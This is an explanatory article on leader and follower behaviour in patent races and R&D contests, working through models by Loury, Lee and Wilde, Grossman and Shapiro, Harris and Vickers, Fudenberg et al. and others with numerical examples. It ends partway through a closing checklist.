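# Leader and laggard behavior in patent races and R&amp;D contests

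## What an innovation race is and what it means to lead one

An innovation race is a competition in which two or more firms pursue the same discovery and the first to make it gains far more than the others. The standard case is the patent race, in which each firm decides how much to spend on research and development (R&D) in the hope of filing first and securing a dominant position in the market (Belleflamme, 2014, *Patent races*). A race does not require a patent, and Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that rivals can often imitate a patented invention anyway. Competition becomes a race when a firm's payoff is much lower for finishing second than for finishing first. Firms are not racing if each lowers its own production costs at its own pace and a little more research brings a little more profit.

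Real races are hard to identify. Belleflamme notes that firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a rival, and gives this as one reason empirical work on patent races is scarce.

The *prize* in an innovation race is the value, in money or otherwise, of reaching the goal first. *Effort* is the resources a firm puts into research at a given moment. The *leader* is the firm closer to the goal, and the *follower*, or laggard, is the firm further from it. The earliest models of patent races could not represent the distinction between leader and follower.

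### Success rates and the chance of being first

Research is uncertain, so effort gives a firm only a chance of success. Economists express that chance as a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the discovery happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A firm with a constant hazard rate of *x* a year has a probability of 1 − e^(−*xt*) of succeeding within *t* years. At a rate of 0.3, the probability of success in the first year is about 26%.

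Suppose one firm works at a rate of 0.3 and its rival at 0.1, and that luck at one firm has no bearing on luck at the other. In any given week the faster firm is three times as likely to succeed, so it collects three out of four first successes. Its chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of the rates, 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. The average wait until somebody succeeds is one divided by the same sum, 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 years. (On its own, the faster firm would need 3.3 years on average.)

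This example takes the rates as given. To predict them, economists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, applied the idea to identical firms that each pay once, at the start, for a hazard rate and then wait. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's paper under the same title and changed one assumption, so that firms pay a running cost that stops as soon as any firm wins.

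That change matters more than one might expect. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, writes both models in the same notation. If the firm's rate is *x*, its cost is *x*²/2, the prize is *V*, the interest rate is *r* and all the rates add up to *S*, its expected profit is

- *xV* / (*r* + *S*) − *x*²/2 when it pays once, at the start;
- (*xV* − *x*²/2) / (*r* + *S*) when it pays every year until someone wins.

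With a prize of 1 and an interest rate of 10%, the equilibria are as follows.

| | Two firms: rate of each | Average wait | Three firms: rate of each | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loury (cost paid once) | 0.50 | 1.0 years | 0.46 | 0.7 years |
| Lee and Wilde (running cost) | 0.70 | 0.7 years | 0.81 | 0.4 years |

When a third firm joins the race, each firm becomes less likely to win. Loury assumes that a firm pays for its research in a lump sum, so the cost of a given effort stays the same and each firm cuts back. Lee and Wilde assume that a firm pays a yearly rate until the race ends. A third firm ends the race sooner, which also lowers the expected cost of a given effort, so each firm works faster. Vickers warns that the two results differ partly because one measures spending as a lump sum and the other as a yearly rate. The example supports this, since with running costs each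 firm's expected total spending falls from 0.16 to 0.13 when the third firm joins, even though its yearly effort rises. In both models, discovery comes earlier when there are more rivals.

### Why nobody is ahead in a memoryless race

In these models each firm fixes its effort at the outset. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, following a related paper of 1981, let firms adjust effort continuously in response to the date and to how much knowledge everyone had accumulated. One might expect a firm with more knowledge to behave differently from a firm with less. It does not: in equilibrium, effort depends on the date alone. It rises over time, but Vickers traced this to the model's fixed final date and to an odd assumption, that firms discount their future costs but not the future prize. With both discounted and the final date pushed far into the future, the model gives the same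 constant effort as Lee and Wilde's. (Reinganum also uses "leader" for the firm that wins and "follower" for the imitator, which is a different thing from position during the race.)

In a *memoryless race*, past research does not raise the present chance of success. This is the case when the probability that *z* units of knowledge are not enough for the discovery is e^(−*z*). If a firm already has *u* units and has not succeeded, the probability that *z* more units will also fail is e^(−(*u*+*z*)) / e^(−*u*) = e^(−*z*), which does not depend on *u*. Similarly, when two people roll dice for the first six, someone who has already rolled fifty times is no closer to winning than someone who has just started.

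The firm with the 75% chance is faster than its rival but not ahead of it. If five years pass without a discovery, which happens about 14% of the time, its chance is still 75% and the average remaining wait is still 2.5 years. If the slower firm then triples its rate to 0.3, the two firms immediately have equal chances. Both Vickers and Fudenberg et al. conclude that models like this do not really describe races.

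The same arithmetic applies to a pause. If the faster firm stops work for a year while its rival carries on at 0.1, the rival has a 9.5% chance of finishing in that year. If the rival doesn't finish, the faster firm resumes with the same 75% chance of winning it had before. The pause therefore lowers its overall chance from 75% to 68%. The firm loses a year of chances to finish, but it doesn't fall behind, because neither firm accumulates progress in this model.

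### What puts a firm ahead

A firm can lead a race only if its past work still improves its chance of winning. One way to model this is to divide the project into steps. In a *multi-stage race*, the first firm to complete every step wins, and a firm's position is the number of steps it has left. Another way is to let knowledge accumulate. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives each firm a hazard rate with two parts, one from current effort and one from the stock of past research. If the second part is zero, the race is memoryless again.

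If the rates are again 0.3 and 0.1, but 0.2 of the faster firm's 0.3 now comes from past research, a one-year pause lowers its rate to 0.2 instead of zero. It is still twice as likely as its rival to win during the pause. With both firms' knowledge held fixed, its overall chance of winning falls only from 75% to 73%. In reality the rival would keep learning during that year, so the pause would also reduce the firm's knowledge relative to its rival's, an effect that a memoryless model cannot show.

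Fudenberg and colleagues measure a firm's position by its expected time left until discovery if both firms spend the same amount. A rich firm that has just started may therefore outspend the leader and still be the follower. They also distinguish *leapfrogging*, in which a follower overtakes the leader in expected progress, from a lucky win by a firm that was behind until the last moment. A follower with no chance of leapfrogging can still win by luck.

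### Solving a race from its end

Once position matters, a firm has to consider how its rival will respond to each move. The usual method is *backward induction*, which means working out what the firm making the last decision in the race would do, then using that answer to solve the decision before it.

Suppose firms A and B each need two steps to win a prize of 10. They take turns, A first, and a firm that skips its turn is out. One step costs 3, and a firm can also rush both steps in a single turn for 12. B announces that if A starts, B will rush. If A believes this, it stays out, and B wins the prize by taking its two steps one at a time, for a total cost of 6. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. But once A has taken its first step, rushing would cost B 12 to win 10, and a single step would cost B 3 and achieve nothing, because A would finish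 on its next turn. B does best to quit. Knowing this, A ignores the announcement, takes both steps and earns 4.

An equilibrium that passes this test at every point in the game is *subgame-perfect*, a concept due to the game theorist Reinhard Selten. Subgame perfection rules out threats that a firm would not carry out. Fudenberg and colleagues remark that without this requirement almost any outcome is possible, including one in which a follower scares off the leader.

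Some later results come from simpler contests in which timing plays no role. In a *lottery contest* (or Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock), a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. In an *all-pay auction*, the firm with the highest effort always wins, and every firm pays for its own effort. With efforts of 30 and 10, the bigger spender wins 75% of the time in the lottery contest and always in the all-pay auction. Loury's formula for a firm's chance of being first is also a share of a total, and *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) treats Tullock contests and Loury's patent race as closely related models. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) reviews laboratory studies that mainly use these two contests and tournaments that reward rank.

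### Two rival predictions

Vickers starts with a running race in which running hurts more at higher speed. A runner who begins far behind may decide that the pain is pointless and stop trying, which lets the runner in front win at a comfortable pace. In less extreme cases, the follower keeps going but makes less effort than the leader, and the gap tends to widen, a pattern called *increasing dominance*. This is the usual result in multi-stage races with random progress. In the two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987), for example, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder still if the follower catches up.

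The opposite prediction is *catch-up behavior*, known in the literature as action-reaction, in which the follower puts in more effort than the leader. Doraszelski's model produces it under some conditions, because the leader's stock of knowledge continues to help it and so reduces its need for new effort, an advantage the follower lacks. The follower's extra effort does not guarantee that it closes the gap, since the leader still benefits from its head start.

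Doraszelski's best-known illustration is the sequencing of the human genome. The company Celera Genomics entered in 1998 as the underdog against the publicly funded Human Genome Project and had a draft by 2000. This is good evidence that a follower need not give up, but weaker evidence that followers try harder than leaders, because the Human Genome Project also sped up sharply, moving its target date from 2005 to 2003.

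The original papers use the two labels differently. Doraszelski applies them to effort within a single race, while Vickers applies them to a series of races and asks whether the firm currently ahead also wins the next patent.

### Spending a lead

A leader can also slow down on purpose. *Spending a lead* means letting rivals close some of the gap in return for something else, such as lower costs, a better product or, for a frontier AI developer, more work on safety. A firm that is six months ahead and spends two months on testing keeps a four-month lead if the follower's pace stays the same. But a follower that had nearly given up may start trying again once the gap narrows, in which case two months of testing would shorten the lead by more than two months.

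Predicting what will happen in a particular race therefore requires answers to a number of questions:

- Does past work raise the present chance of success? If not, there is no lead to spend.
- How far is each firm from the goal, in steps or in expected time, and how quickly does each learn of the other's progress?
- Can the follower leapfrog, or can it only hope to get lucky?
- How much does each firm want the prize, how patient is it, and how good is it at research? In Vickers's work with Christopher Harris, the lead needed to make a rival give up depends on all of these as well as on distance.
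- What does the loser get, and does it care which rival wins?
- Can a firm take bigger gambles, or finish sooner with a worse product?
- Is the goal possible at all, and what does one firm's lack of success tell the others?
- Could the rivals end the race by a licence, a joint venture or a purchase?
- Can progress towards the goal itself do damage, and who would bear it?

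## Working out how hard the leader and the follower will try

The simplest race in which a firm can be ahead has two steps. Grossman and Shapiro start from Lee and Wilde's model with running costs and add a single intermediate result, so that the two steps can stand for research and development. The intermediate result earns nothing by itself, but no firm can begin the second step without it. Two identical firms each choose a success rate *p* for the step they are on, at a cost of *c*(*p*) per unit of time. The loser gets nothing, and each firm learns at once when its rival completes a step. (Grossman and Shapiro call delayed news more realistic, but leave it out because each firm would then have to keep revising its guess about the other.)

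A firm can be in one of four positions: level at the start, one step ahead, one step behind, or level with one step left. Progress within each step is memoryless, so effort stays constant until a firm completes its step.

Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 10 and the cost is 100 + *p*², where *p* is the success rate. The fixed part of the cost, 100, is what a firm pays to stay in the race, and the squared term means that each increase in the success rate costs more than the last. A discount rate of 10 implies a very long unit of time. Dividing every rate by 200 converts the results to yearly figures, with a discount rate of 5% and a fixed cost of 0.5 a year.

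### Solving the last step first

Backward induction starts where both firms have one step left. Let *T* be the value of that position to a firm, meaning the profit it can expect from then on, and let *q* be its rival's success rate. Then

10*T* = −(100 + *p*²) + *p*(100 − *T*) + *q*(0 − *T*).

This equation treats the position as an asset. The left side is the return that the discount rate requires. On the right side, the firm pays its running cost, exchanges *T* for 100 at rate *p*, and loses *T* at rate *q*.

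Raising *p* by one unit adds 2*p* to the running cost and 100 − *T* to the expected gain per unit of time. The firm does best when these are equal, at 2*p* = 100 − *T*. With this cost function, a firm's effort is always half of what it would gain from its next success.

The firms are identical, so *q* equals *p*. Replacing *T* with 100 − 2*p* gives 3*p*² − 80*p* − 1100 = 0. The positive solution is *p* = 36.7, which makes *T* 26.7.

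With *T* known, the position in which one firm is ahead can be solved. Let *L* be the leader's value and *F* the follower's, with *p* the leader's rate and *q* the follower's:

- 10*L* = −(100 + *p*²) + *p*(100 − *L*) + *q*(26.7 − *L*), with 2*p* = 100 − *L*;
- 10*F* = −(100 + *q*²) + *q*(26.7 − *F*) + *p*(0 − *F*), with 2*q* = 26.7 − *F*.

The leader's next success wins the prize, while the follower's only produces a tie. Solving the four equations together gives *L* = 44.5 and *F* = 1.5. At the start, each firm's next success would make it the leader and its rival's would make it the follower. If *B* is the value at the beginning, then

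10*B* = −(100 + *p*²) + *p*(44.5 − *B*) + *p*(1.5 − *B*), with 2*p* = 44.5 − *B*.

| Position | Gain from next success | Effort (*p*) | Success rate per year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 35.7 | 17.8 | 0.089 | 8.8 |
| Leader | 55.5 | 27.7 | 0.139 | 44.5 |
| Follower | 25.1 | 12.6 | 0.063 | 1.5 |
| Level with one step left | 73.3 | 36.7 | 0.183 | 26.7 |

The leader finishes before the follower catches up 69% of the time and wins half of the remaining races, so its overall chance of winning is 84%. The follower has a 16% chance of winning 100, but its position is worth only 1.5 because it has to pay for two more steps, and the second would be the most expensive phase of the race.

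If the leader loses its lead, the value of its position falls by about 18, from 44.5 to 26.7. Risking the lead reduces that value much less. Suppose the leader pauses for a year, paying only its fixed cost, while the follower keeps to its usual pace. The follower has a 6% chance of catching up during that year. The leader's chance of winning falls from 84% to 82%, and the value of its position falls by about 3.6. Only about 1 of that comes from the risk of a tie, and the rest from the delay and the fixed cost.

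### Why a tie raises both efforts

If the follower catches up, its effort nearly triples, from 12.6 to 36.7, because its next success would now win the race. The former leader's effort also rises, from 27.7 to 36.7, although it still has one step to go. Its current position has become worth less, so it has more to gain from finishing.

In this model, a firm also works harder when its rival does, because a faster rival reduces the value of the firm's current position and so increases the gain from succeeding. If the former follower stayed at 12.6 after drawing level, the former leader would raise its effort only to 31.0. The rest of the rise, to 36.7, is a response to the rival's faster pace. The two firms together spend 5.6 a year while one is ahead and 14.4 a year once they are level. This higher spending in a tie is also the main drawback of licensing the intermediate result to the follower.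 *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports laboratory races in which effort was also highest in a tie.

So the follower holds back because catching up is worth so little, not because of the leader's pace. As long as the follower stays in the race, a faster leader makes it work harder.

The same reasoning explains why the leader works harder than the follower. The next completed step will either give the leader the prize or produce a tie. The difference between those outcomes is worth 73.3 to the leader and 26.7 to the follower. If the firms could settle a tie instantly and at no cost, each would expect 50 from it, and they would have equal amounts at stake. A real tie is worth less than half the prize to each firm because both must spend money and time to break it. Grossman and Shapiro use this fact to prove that the leader always works harder, and their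 proof holds for any cost function in which each increase in the success rate costs more than the last.

Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, an unpublished draft he abandoned because so many similar papers were appearing, isolates the mechanism in a different model. Two players compete over a fixed number of periods, and in each period either one is ahead or they are level. In the last period, with no later fight to consider, the leader and the follower try equally hard. In every earlier period the leader tries harder. Both players try hardest when they are level, so a follower that draws level faces a harder fight in the next period, while a leader that stays ahead avoids one. Rasmusen assumes that effort is as useful for defending a lead as for attacking one. If effort could not protect a lead, a leader in this model would have no reason to make any.

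### When the follower quits

The follower can also quit. It should stay only if catching up is worth more than the lowest cost per expected success. With costs of 100 + *p*², the cost per expected success is 100/*p* + *p*, which reaches its minimum of 20 at *p* = 10. When the prize is 100, a tie is worth 26.7 to the follower, so it stays, though not by a wide margin. When the prize is 80 or less, a tie is worth 20 or less, so the follower quits.

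Both firms will still enter the race for any prize above about 55. If the prize is between 55 and 80, each firm knows from the start that whichever falls behind will leave at once, so the first step decides who wins.

Grossman and Shapiro also simulated the model with many other parameter values. The follower was most likely to quit when the fixed cost was large, the prize was small, costs rose steeply with the success rate or the discount rate was high.

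### What taking the lead does to a firm's own effort

In the worked example, the firm that completes the first step raises its effort from 17.8 to 27.7, and its rival cuts back from 17.8 to 12.6. Grossman and Shapiro describe this as the typical pattern, but their theorem shows only that the leader tries harder than the follower at the same moment. A firm that takes the lead can try more or less hard than it did before.

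Being closer to the prize raises the leader's effort, because the leader discounts the prize less. Grossman and Shapiro call this the pure progress effect. But the leader's rival has probably slowed down or quit, which gives the leader less reason to hurry.

Both effects appear when the prize is smaller. With a prize of 60 and the same cost function, the follower quits as soon as it falls behind.

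| Prize of 60 | Each firm at the start | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 10 | 11.1 | 18.3 | 0 |
| Discount rate 0 | 15.5 | 10.0 | 0 |

When the firms discount the future, the new leader speeds up even though it no longer has a rival. When they don't, being closer to the prize has no effect on effort, and the leader slows to the pace at which success costs least. The leader tries harder than the follower in both cases, but taking the lead makes a firm try harder only when the firms discount the future.

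The leader may slow down even if the follower stays in the race. This happened in a few of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, all of which had costs that rose only gently with the success rate. In most cases with an active follower, though, the leader sped up.

The effect of falling behind is ambiguous in theory too. Grossman and Shapiro show that a follower can speed up after losing the first step, although none of the simulations produced this. Suppose the prize is 100, nobody discounts the future, and a firm can choose only between a success rate of 1, which is free, and a success rate of 2, which costs 27 per unit of time. In one equilibrium, both firms start at the slow rate and switch to the fast one when either gets ahead, with the follower speeding up because the leader has. This result depends on there being only two speeds, so it is weak evidence that a real follower would do the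 same.

### Races in which only the gap matters

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Their main model is one-dimensional, so the gap between the firms is enough to describe the state of the race. It is a *tug-of-war*, in which each round won moves a marker one step and victory requires a set net lead. They find that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. In a two-dimensional race, where each firm's distance from the finish matters, they get the same results only under certain conditions. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, finds a similar pattern with more general costs and firms that may differ in strength.

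If firms in a tug-of war try harder as the gap between them closes, a firm that moves from level to ahead eases off. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the leader usually speeds up because its success also brings the end of the race nearer. In a tug-of-war, by contrast, a win by the follower cancels a win by the leader and puts both back where they were.

Both firms spend less once one takes the lead, as a small example shows. Suppose each round is a lottery contest, the first firm to lead by two rounds wins 100, and there is no discounting. When the firms are level, each spends 18.0. When one is a round ahead, the leader spends 12.3 and the follower spends 2.8. The follower wins that round 19% of the time, and both then spend 18.0 again.

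A race to a fixed number of wins can produce the same pattern. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, surveys such races and works through the case in which one firm needs one more win and the other needs two. Suppose again that the rounds are lottery contests and the prize is 100. If the score reaches one win each, each firm spends 25 on the deciding round and has an expected profit of 25. At 1–0, winning the next round rather than losing it is therefore worth 75 to the leader (100 instead of 25) and 25 to the follower (25 instead of nothing). The leader spends 14.1 and the follower 4.7. Each firm spent 16.4 in the opening round, so the leader spends less after winning it, but still three times as much as the follower.

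Konrad calls this the *discouragement effect*. Disadvantaged players try less because even a win would only take them back to a hard fight. The effect can also make effort very high early in the race, because an early win makes the later rounds much easier.

Economists use the same term for a different claim, that contests between unequal players draw out less effort than contests between equals. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, show that this claim has no robust basis in one-shot contests. In one of their examples, the stronger player raises its effort by more than the weaker one cuts back, so total effort rises with inequality. Their criticism does not apply to the argument about position, which depends on what happens after the follower catches up. But it does mean that a difference in research ability between two firms is not enough to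 predict low total effort.

### A tug-of-war without luck

In these examples, the firm that spends less in a round sometimes wins it by luck. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) removes the luck by making each round an all-pay auction. This makes the contest easier to solve exactly, and it leads a discouraged firm to spend nothing at all.

Suppose the prize is 100, victory requires a net lead of two, and firms value a payment one round away at 90% of its face value. When the firms are level, each picks its effort at random between 0 and 81, the value of winning the prize two rounds later, and spends 40.5 on average. After that round, neither firm spends anything, and the leader wins. The follower could easily win the next round, since the leader isn't trying, but it spends nothing because winning would only make the firms level again. Being level is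 worth nothing to the follower, since each firm would again spend, on average, as much as it expects to gain.

When the firms differ in strength, they compete only in one or two adjacent positions away from the middle, which Konrad and Kovenock call tipping states. Suppose victory requires a net lead of three, and firm A values the prize at 150 while B values it at 100. (The result is the same if they value the prize equally but effort costs A a third less.) At the 90% discount factor, A wins from the level position without competition, and the two compete only when B is one or two rounds ahead. At 95%, B gives up even when it is one round ahead, and they compete only when it is two ahead. Relative strength matters more, and distance from victory less, when the firms are more patient.

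Spending falls to zero in these results because the model removes all luck, so the zeros poorly predict what a real laboratory would spend. A follower with some chance of a lucky win, like the one above that spent 2.8, still makes a small effort.

### What keeps a follower trying

In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) model a tug-of-war with luck in each round and let the net lead required for victory grow without limit. According to their analysis, a follower that is far enough behind gives up however many rounds remain, and the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%.

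Deng and colleagues attribute this to the rule that only the number of wins counts, not their order, so an early win never loses its value. They compare the tug-of-war with a contest won by the first player to take a set number of rounds in a row, where a single loss wipes out the lead. As the required run gets longer, the leader's chance of winning with any given lead approaches 50%, and total effort approaches the full value of the prize. A tug-of-war that may be reset to its starting position after any round keeps the follower trying for the same reason. To predict whether a follower will persist, one therefore needs to know how suddenly a lead could disappear, for instance because a new technique makes earlier work obsolete.

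The follower's response also depends on whether the leader's results stay exclusive. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026), additional research by the firm that is spending more makes the other firm's research less effective if results stay exclusive, but more effective if knowledge leaks out through imitation, reverse engineering or staff who change jobs. Lottery contests allow only the exclusive case, so they may overstate how much the follower is discouraged in an industry where secrets are hard to keep. However, the paper models a single round and uses "ahead" to mean spending more, so it does not show how a race with spillovers would unfold.

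Finally, a follower may have reasons to win a round that have nothing to do with the final prize. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) models a race without luck in which each round also carries a smaller prize. In R&D, this prize could be a saving in some other line of production. Suppose the first firm to win three rounds gets 100, each round is worth another 10, and the leader is ahead 2–0. Without the smaller prizes, the follower would give up. With them, both firms compete for the 10 alone, because the leader expects to win the race whatever happens in this round. The follower therefore wins the round half of the time. At 2–1, the leader has 110 at stake and the follower still has only 10, so the follower's chance of drawing level drops to 4.5%. If each round is worth 50 instead of 10, that chance is 17%.

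## Checking whether a small lead drives the follower out

In Grossman and Shapiro's race, a follower a whole step behind stays in if the prize is large enough. Fudenberg and colleagues show that under other conditions, a one-day lead makes the follower quit. They call this *ε-preemption*. *Preemption* means moving early, or holding a lead, so that rivals give up or never enter, and ε is the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small number. Their three models differ in whether the follower can become the leader.

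### A lead that the follower cannot overturn

In the first model, a firm's success rate depends only on its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on the research. Every firm works at the same fixed pace, so a late starter cannot catch up, and a firm that stops cannot return.

Suppose the success rate starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each year of experience. The prize is 100, research costs 20 a year and nobody discounts the future. A firm on its own would need 4.0 years and make a profit of 21, on average. If two firms started together and neither quit, the race would last 2.8 years on average. Each would spend an average of 56 for an even chance of winning 100, for an expected loss of 6.

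If one firm had a one-month head start and both worked until the discovery, the follower would win 49% of the time. Yet with no way to leapfrog the leader, the follower quits immediately.

A firm's prospects improve with experience because the early months cost money and produce little. If both firms keep going, then 2.7 months after the follower enters, the leader can expect to break even against a rival that never quits. The follower can expect this only after 4.2 months. So at 2.7 months the leader is certain to stay, and the follower leaves because it would lose about 2 by continuing. Just before then, the leader knows the follower will soon leave, so it accepts a short period of losses, and the follower cannot outlast it. The same argument applies to each earlier moment, back to the day the follower enters.

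This result depends on the race being too small for both firms to expect a profit. If research cost 15 a year instead of 20, the follower would expect a profit of about 7 even against a leader that never quit, so a month's head start would not drive it out.

### Overtaking through a preliminary discovery

The second model adds a preliminary discovery that a firm must make before it can work on the patent. Experience raises the success rate in the first stage but not in the second. If the follower makes the preliminary discovery first, it takes the lead, however far behind it was.

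Suppose the prize is again 100. The second stage costs 20 a year and has a success rate of 0.5, so it is worth 60 to a firm that has it to itself and 30 to each of two firms. The first stage costs 22 a year. Thanks to its experience the leader has a success rate of 0.6 there, against the follower's 0.5. (In the original model these rates keep rising. Holding them fixed makes the arithmetic easier.)

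Once one firm makes the preliminary discovery, the other can at best join it in a second stage worth 30. At a discovery rate of 0.5 or 0.6 a year, the firm left behind would expect to gain 15 or 18 a year, less than its cost of 22, so it quits. Being first to the preliminary discovery is therefore worth 60. The follower, with a rate of 0.5, expects to gain 30 a year from trying to be first, which more than covers its costs, so it stays. It has a 45% chance of making the discovery first and driving the leader out. If both firms had to continue until one of them won the patent, however, the follower would expect to lose 4.

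A larger lead can still drive the follower out. If the leader's rate were 0.75, it would carry on even after the follower had made the preliminary discovery, since 0.75 × 30 is 22.5. The discovery would then be worth only 42 to the follower, or 21 a year, so the follower would quit at the start. When rates rise over time, as in the original model, a follower may work until a certain date and then leave, because by then the leader has too much experience for the follower's discovery to make it quit.

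### Overtaking unseen

In the third model, research involves no luck. Each period, a firm advances either one step or two, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends. The first firm to cover a set distance wins. If both arrive in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides an exact tie.

Let the prize be 100, a single step cost 8 and a double step cost 20. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If the leader were certain to take a single step, the follower would sprint by taking a double step, paying 20 for an even chance at the prize, worth 50. The follower would quit if the leader were certain to sprint, but then the leader would waste money by sprinting. Both firms therefore randomize in equilibrium, with the leader taking a single step 40% of the time and the follower sprinting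 24% of the time. The follower forces a tie in about 10% of races and wins half of those, so its expected profit is zero.

A follower two steps behind drops out. Even if it sped up its research without the leader noticing, it would still be one step behind when the leader found out, and that position is worth nothing. The leader then continues at the cheap pace. If the firms start level, they research intensively and at high cost until one drops out or the race ends.

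The size of lead needed to drive the follower out depends on how quickly the leader learns of the follower's progress. If the lag is half as long, a follower can gain only half a step before the leader notices, so it stays in the race only if it is no more than half a step behind. As the lag shrinks towards zero, the model returns to ε-preemption. Fudenberg and colleagues think a slightly disadvantaged follower could expect a positive profit if discovery were uncertain enough and the lag long enough.

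Secrecy by the follower helps keep it in the race. Secrecy also affects when a firm releases a result, since the firm may release early for fear that a rival is about to. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models this problem. Where progress is dangerous, what rivals can observe affects safety as well as effort.

### When the firm in front is not the leader

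These models treat the firms as identical except for their head start. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) lets them differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are and how much progress costs them. The firms take turns choosing how far to advance, and luck again plays no part.

Vickers solves the race by working backward from the finish. Each firm has a maximum distance that it could cover in one move without spending more than the prize is worth to it. If firm A is close enough to finish in one such move and firm B is not, B cannot win, because A would finish on its next turn if it had to. B gives up and A can take its time. Vickers calls these positions A's *safety zone*. If both firms are close enough to finish, the race is in a *trigger zone*, where whoever moves first wins. Further back, a firm wins if it can move into its safety zone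 before its rival does. As moves become more frequent, the trigger zones shrink to a line, and it almost never matters who moves first.

Vickers works out that line for a particular case. If progress is proportional to the square root of spending and both firms are equally patient, a firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can be almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival quit.

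The winner often behaves as if it were alone. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares it to a boat in a sailing race that can stay in front without more sail if it keeps blocking its rival's wind. The comparison applies to races in which the leader can guarantee the outcome, which it cannot do when each step depends on luck, as in Grossman and Shapiro's race.

### A leader with a market to protect

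Sometimes the leader is an *incumbent*, a firm that already sells a product the discovery would compete with. It may be no closer to the discovery than an *entrant* from outside, but it has more to lose.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modelled competition between an incumbent and an entrant in 1982 as an auction in which the firm that spends the most on research wins the patent. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 and each firm earns 35 if the entrant gets the patent. The incumbent will pay up to 65 to keep its monopoly, while the entrant will pay only up to 35 to get in. The difference of 30 is the total profit that the two firms would lose by competing. The incumbent therefore wins the patent, though it may never use it.

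This result is fragile. If either of two patents would let the entrant in, the incumbent has to outbid it on both, at a cost of 70, which is more than keeping the monopoly is worth. Vickers shows that the problem grows with each additional way into the market. The auction also leaves out the possibility of selling the patent afterwards. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) argues that if firms can make such trades, an entrant that is better at research always wins.

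*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1982), a working paper published in a journal the next year, posed the main challenge. In its model, spending raises a firm's success rate but doesn't guarantee success. Suppose the new technology makes the old one worthless and is worth 100 to whoever finds it, while the incumbent's current business is worth 60 if nobody does. The entrant would gain 100 by winning. If the entrant poses little threat, the incumbent would gain only 40, because it would be replacing its own profits. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. The incumbent therefore spends less than the entrant, and the entrant is more likely to win.

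The size of this effect depends on the speed of the race. The table uses a discount rate of 5% and a yearly research cost of 200 times the square of the success rate, except in the last row, where the cost is five times as high.

| What the discovery does | Incumbent's success rate | Entrant's success rate | Entrant's chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the entrant share the market (100 alone, 35 each) | 0.072 | 0.068 | 49% |
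| Replaces the old technology | 0.160 | 0.176 | 52% |
| Replaces it, with costlier research | 0.029 | 0.040 | 58% |

The first row uses the payoffs from the auction. Uncertainty reduces the incumbent's chance of winning from certain to about even. In the second row the entrant is only slightly ahead, because an incumbent that expects to lose its old profits soon has less reason to protect them. The gap widens when discovery is slow. Gilbert adds that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, an incumbent may invest at more than twice the entrant's rate even under uncertainty.

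Gilbert and Newbery replied that the order of moves explained the disagreement better than uncertainty did. They had a point, since they could construct a race without uncertainty in which the entrant was more likely to win. Vickers reviewed the exchange and concluded that the order of moves and uncertainty both matter, and that the replacement effect is real.

In *Innovation by Leaders*, Etro keeps the uncertainty but lets the incumbent commit to its research spending first. With a fixed number of rivals, the incumbent spends even less than in Reinganum's model. When it spends less, its rivals do too, so the incumbent keeps its current profits for longer.

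If anyone can enter, the result reverses. Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 5%, entry costs 10 and research costs 350 times the square of the success rate. Firms keep entering until the expected profit from joining is zero, which happens when all the success rates add up to 0.66. If the incumbent did less research, new entrants would fill the gap, so holding back would not make its old profits last longer, and the replacement effect disappears. The incumbent chooses a rate of 0.143, and each of four entrants chooses 0.129. Etro concludes that a market with a lasting leader may be more competitive, while constant changes of leader suggest barriers to entry. That inference depends on the assumption that incumbents can commit first, which fails if an incumbent can quietly cut its research budget later.

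### Moving the finishing line

A follower that can neither overtake nor outspend the leader may still be able to set the leader back by publishing its own results. Patents protect only what is new, so published results can't be patented, and the leader has to get further before it can file. *Defensive Publications in an R&amp;D Race* (Bar, 2006) finds that firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. Publication sets both firms back and prolongs the race, and patient firms are more likely to publish.

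Publishing can help the follower. For example, if the leader needs one more step, the follower needs two, and each is equally likely to complete the next one, the follower wins 25% of the time. If the follower publishes and the leader then needs two steps and the follower three, the follower's chance rises to 31%.

Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, argue that a follower has an incentive to publish its results only when it has little chance of leapfrogging the leader. A leader may also publish, to reduce its rival's expected winnings and so persuade it to quit. Publication is therefore poor evidence of whether a firm is ahead or behind.

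### Before calling a race over

A visible lead says little until one has checked the following:

- Would the follower lose money if the leader never quit? If not, it has no reason to leave, and the size of the lead hardly matters.
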